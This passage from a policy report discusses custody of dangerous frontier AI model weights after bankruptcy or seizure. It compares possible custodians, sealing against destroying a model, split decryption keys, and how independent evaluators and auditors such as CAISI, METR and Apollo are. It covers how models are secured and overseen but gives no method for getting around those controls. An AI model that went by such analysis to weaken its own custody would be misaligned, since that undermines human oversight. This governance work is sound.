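A bankruptcy estate can usually abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, including an old model that nobody wants. In 1986, the Supreme Court barred estates from abandoning contaminated waste sites in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. Probably no current law would treat abandoned weights the same way. If the weights were abandoned, an unpaid cloud company could be left with the encrypted files, and former employees with the keys.

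Under bankruptcy law, when a company wants to sell customers' personal data contrary to its own privacy policy, the court must appoint an independent ombudsman to advise on the sale. The judge in the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, appointed one before the sale of its customers' DNA data. Congress could require a similar adviser when a bankrupt developer sells model weights. The adviser would assess each bidder's security and confirm that the estate had accounted for every copy.

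## Who could receive a dangerous model, and who could supervise the transfer?

If a government or court took a model away from its developer, the right recipient would depend on what they had to do with it. Keeping one encrypted copy offline requires a secure room and a small, trusted staff. Studying the model also requires chips and researchers, and running it for the public requires most of the resources of a large AI company.

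### Five possible custodians

The ratings in the table are inferences from the evidence on security and law in earlier sections, and from what each kind of organisation normally does.

| Candidate | Security | Able to run the model | Incentive to use it | Legal accountability | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer | SL3 at best | Yes | Very strong | Courts, regulators, state AI laws | Theft, or a competitor gains a dangerous ability |
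| Cloud provider | Varies by site | Yes | Strong if it also builds models | Courts and contracts | Theft, possibly of other customers' models too |
| National laboratory or security agency | Long experience of guarding secrets from states | Large laboratories, probably | Strong for an agency that spies or fights | Legislature and inspectors, but courts see little of secret work | Theft, or secret use by the state |
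| Non-profit trustee | Weak unless somebody else guards the files | Usually not | Weak | Courts and its founding documents | Theft |
| International body | Depends on the host country | Only with a borrowed data centre | Weak for the body, strong for its members | A treaty, often with immunity from national courts | Theft, seizure by the host, or deadlock |

Another developer could put the model back into service fastest. That would be useful if network defenders depend on the model and the original developer has gone bankrupt or cannot protect it. If the danger lies in the model itself, a competitor is a poor choice. It would receive a free copy of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and could learn some of the methods used to train it from the weights. It might not protect the model any better, since the Financial Times' sources placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at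 or just below SL3.

A cloud provider may already store the encrypted files, in which case the parties might only have to move the keys. But the largest providers are not neutral. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three build their own models.

The US national laboratories have supercomputers, guards and staff used to secret work. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. This suggests that such a site can host a frontier model, although OpenAI kept its own copies and so did not transfer custody. A security agency may be equally good at keeping secrets, but it would have a direct use for a model good at hacking.

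A non-profit trustee has little reason to exploit the model but probably cannot afford to defend it against a state. It would be more useful holding one share of the decryption key. A laboratory could then guard the encrypted files, several organisations could hold key shares, and a statute or court order could limit what anyone may do with the model. No single organisation would have full custody. This arrangement would cause delays, because several people would have to agree before investigators could run even one test.

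### Sealing the model or destroying it

If the parties decide that nobody should use the model, they can seal it or destroy every copy they know of. Sealing means keeping an encrypted copy that nobody may open without a new decision.

Governments have had to choose whether to keep or destroy the smallpox virus. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, two laboratories, one in the US and one in Russia, kept the official stocks. The organisation's members have repeatedly postponed destroying them, partly because researchers wanted the virus to develop tests, vaccines and drugs. In 2014, workers found six forgotten vials in a storage room near Washington, and some still contained live virus. The official list of stocks had been incomplete for decades, and a developer's list of model copies could be incomplete in the same way.

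The longer a sealed model is kept, the more likely it is to be stolen at some point. If a well-guarded copy has a 3% chance of theft each year, the chance is about 6% over two years and 26% over ten. A theft would usually do less damage in the later years, because open models catch up and defenders have time to prepare. But the copy also becomes less useful as investigators finish their work. A sealed model should therefore have an expiry date, after which the custodian destroys it unless somebody makes a good case for keeping it.

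Destroying a model achieves less if the developer still has the code, training data and staff to train a similar one. The same problem exists with viruses. In 2017, Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Destroying a model without restricting retraining mainly delays a replacement, though a delay of several months could be valuable to people repairing the software such a model can attack.

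### The case for and against government custody

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares three kinds of project for developing frontier AI: a private one, a national one, and a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies. The national project ranks best on security, because a state can impose strict controls on staff, buildings and computers, but it ranks worst on the risk of misuse and the risk of a race or conflict with other states. Private projects are the most feasible, since several already exist, but they rank worst on security, safety and legitimacy. The allied partnership ranks second on security, worst on feasibility and best on everything else.

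These are one researcher's judgements about building AI, and Belfield notes that the field has no consensus on them. Guarding a single finished model is a much smaller job than building AI, but the main trade-off probably still applies, because a government that can keep thieves out can also keep out people who might notice it misusing the model.

A government's powers are a better argument for having it protect a dangerous model than for having it take possession of the model. A government can post armed guards, prosecute intruders and check employees against intelligence files, but it can also do much of this for a private site, as the June 2026 memorandum on partnerships with AI companies envisages.

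Classified intelligence is harder to share with a company. An agency may learn that a foreign service is about to attack a particular data centre but be unable to explain how it knows without exposing a source. A government custodian could act on the warning at once. If a company held the model, the agency could brief a few cleared employees, as agencies do in the defence industry, but those employees would have to persuade their colleagues to shut down a profitable service without saying why.

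Governments also have decades of experience with secrets. Their staff already accept conditions that AI researchers would resist, including vetting, which Belfield notes can cover finances, drug use and sexual preferences. But governments have also had serious security failures. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. In 2015, US officials disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on about 21.5 million people from a federal personnel agency. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the National Security Agency (NSA). The next year, criminals and states used one of these tools in attacks that disrupted British hospitals and many companies.

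The leaked hacking tools are a worrying precedent because they were dangerous digital files that nobody could recall after the leak. Defenders of government custody can fairly answer that these agencies face the most capable attackers in the world, and that companies may have lost just as much without telling anyone. The public record does not allow a comparison of their failure rates.

The most serious objection to giving a government custody of a model is that it could use advanced AI to undermine democracy at home, as Belfield warns. He points out that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid its funding from Congress and the vice president. Leaving the model with a company also concentrates power, in this case in unelected executives. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to relying on a few chief executives' discretion, but does not consider a review by intelligence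 officials and industry any better. Split keys, court oversight and whistleblower protection would reduce the danger whether a government or a company held the model, and would work best if at least one key share were outside the government's control.

Military use is a more immediate concern, at least in the US. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* recounts the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. After that dispute, a developer might well suspect that the government wanted to use a model rather than contain it. Congress could give custody to a laboratory and prohibit any operational use, but a later Congress could remove that prohibition, and outsiders would find it hard to detect a secret exception. Other countries might also treat the transfer as preparation for an attack.

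Most of the people who understand a frontier model work for its developer. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is much higher. The shortage of outside experts matters little for a sealed copy, which needs guards more than researchers. The developer could lend its engineers to the laboratory for an investigation, but somebody would have to check their work if the developer's mistakes had caused the danger.

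These arguments support transferring the model to a civilian laboratory that stores it and lets investigators study it for a fixed period. They give much less support to transferring it to a security agency that wants to operate it.

### Could an international body hold a model?

Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would develop safety standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to the benefits of AI. Holding models is not among these tasks. To encourage states to join, the countries that control the supply of advanced chips would sell them only to members in good standing.

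Critics have made three main objections to the nuclear comparison, and Belfield answers each:

- States do not agree on how dangerous frontier AI is, as they did about nuclear technology when the IAEA began in 1957. Belfield replies that the leading states already see possible risks to national security, and that tests of new models will provide evidence about how serious they are.
- AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that training it is very physical, and expects the largest runs by 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity.
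- The IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful.

The second reply works for monitoring training but not for custody, because a custodian has to guard the trained model, which Belfield accepts may be intangible. The IAEA has some experience as an owner. Since 2019, it has held a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states to buy if their normal supply fails. But the uranium is stored in cylinders that inspectors can count, so holding it is poor preparation for guarding a file that a thief can copy unnoticed.

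An international custodian would also need a building in some country, and that country's government could seize it. Splitting the decryption key among several parties reduces this problem. Belfield describes "multiparty control", in which chips start a large training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. The same principle could apply to a stored model. For example, the US might guard the encrypted files while Britain, Japan and an international agency held the key shares that investigators would need to decrypt the files.

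Belfield worries that shared decision-making could lead to deadlock. Deadlock is less of a problem for a sealed model, which stays sealed until the members agree. It would be dangerous if defenders urgently needed the model, or if the host country came under attack and the model had to be moved or destroyed.

The politics look unfavourable for now. Belfield considers a joint US–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage would be too high. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. If the US hesitates to let even a close ally test a model, it is unlikely to let an international body keep one.

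### Five tests of a supervisor's independence

The supervisor has to be independent of both the sender and the recipient. It should pass five tests.

If the developer pays the supervisor when the transfer is complete, the supervisor has a reason to overlook problems that would delay it. It would be safer for all large developers to pay into a fund in advance, and for a court or regulator to choose who receives the money.

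The supervisor should have no stake in the outcome. It should own no shares in either party, do no other business with them, and have no use for the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets some of these conditions for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

**Technical access.** The supervisor needs access to storage records, logs, contracts and staff, including from before the transfer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument is even stronger for a handover, since someone who has worked inside the company for months is more likely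 to know where the copies are.

Holding a share of the decryption key does not necessarily let the supervisor stop a transfer. If any three of five shareholders can rebuild the key, three others can proceed without the supervisor. To prevent this, the sender could encrypt the package a second time under a key that only the supervisor holds, with a sealed spare at a court in case the supervisor loses it. The parties also need to agree on what happens to the model when a transfer is stopped. Both sides may have a copy by then, so the safest pause would leave both copies encrypted and offline.

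The supervisor should tell the responsible authority about serious problems immediately and later publish an account that includes what it could not check. A party that dislikes the findings should not be able to suppress them.

### How existing bodies measure up

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the US government. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. The announcement does not say whether CAISI receives the weights or only queries models that remain on a developer's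 machines.

CAISI has separate funding but does not meet other requirements. Its agreements are voluntary, and Hatheway notes that CAISI presents itself as the industry's main contact in government rather than as an independent evaluator. It is also part of the US government, so it could not independently supervise a transfer to a US laboratory.

The centre's position has since weakened. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* confirms. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent head, and has been told to report informally to the White House. It has also stopped publishing its safety assessments.

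The UK's AI Security Institute would be more independent of an American sender and recipient, but it has no authority to stop a transfer in the US. It gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements, and in October 2026 a British minister confirmed that it was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. As with CAISI, access for testing does not show that it holds weights. The minister acknowledged in The Indian Express that a country that depends on others' technology cannot assume its access is permanent.

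Illinois' SB 315 provides for auditors of frontier developers. A legal mandate makes these auditors harder to shut out than ones a company invites. An auditor can usually check whether a company follows its safety rules through records, interviews and tests, without holding the weights. To supervise a handover, however, the auditor would have to be present while it happened and be able to halt it.

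Six companies agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator under the White House accord of September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord also requires a board committee to receive the auditor's reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the accord is meant to check safeguards, not to transfer models.

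### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, described certain architecture details only as something Anthropic could redact. The difference would matter in a handover, because a supervisor who is not allowed to know how a model is built would struggle to confirm that the delivery is complete.

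METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tested the duty to report. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that evidence was removed but have to trust METR's judgement about what it contained.

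Anthropic's other evaluators have less independence or less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. METR is in a better position, but Hatheway notes that it too accepts computing credits from the companies it works with.

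On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo, for example, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

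These agreements come closest to the handling of weights. OpenAI gives the assessors access to model checkpoints, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings. Both can take place on OpenAI's own machines. The published terms that Mowshowitz quotes do not establish whether any assessor can copy or remove the files. There is therefore no clear public evidence that any of these evaluators or auditors holds a frontier developer's unreleased weights independently of the developer.

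That is sensible for their present work, because every extra copy is another target. Their lack of power to stop a developer is a more serious weakness. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give senior federal officials that power. They could halt development or use of a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Government examiners would supervise each large developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

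ARI starts with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for private ones yet. If such a market develops, each developer would eventually have two private examiners for each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. A transfer could have two supervisors chosen the same way, who must both approve the release of the key. If the recipient were a government laboratory, a court would have to appoint the second supervisor, because otherwise the government would be choosing who checks its own side of the transfer.
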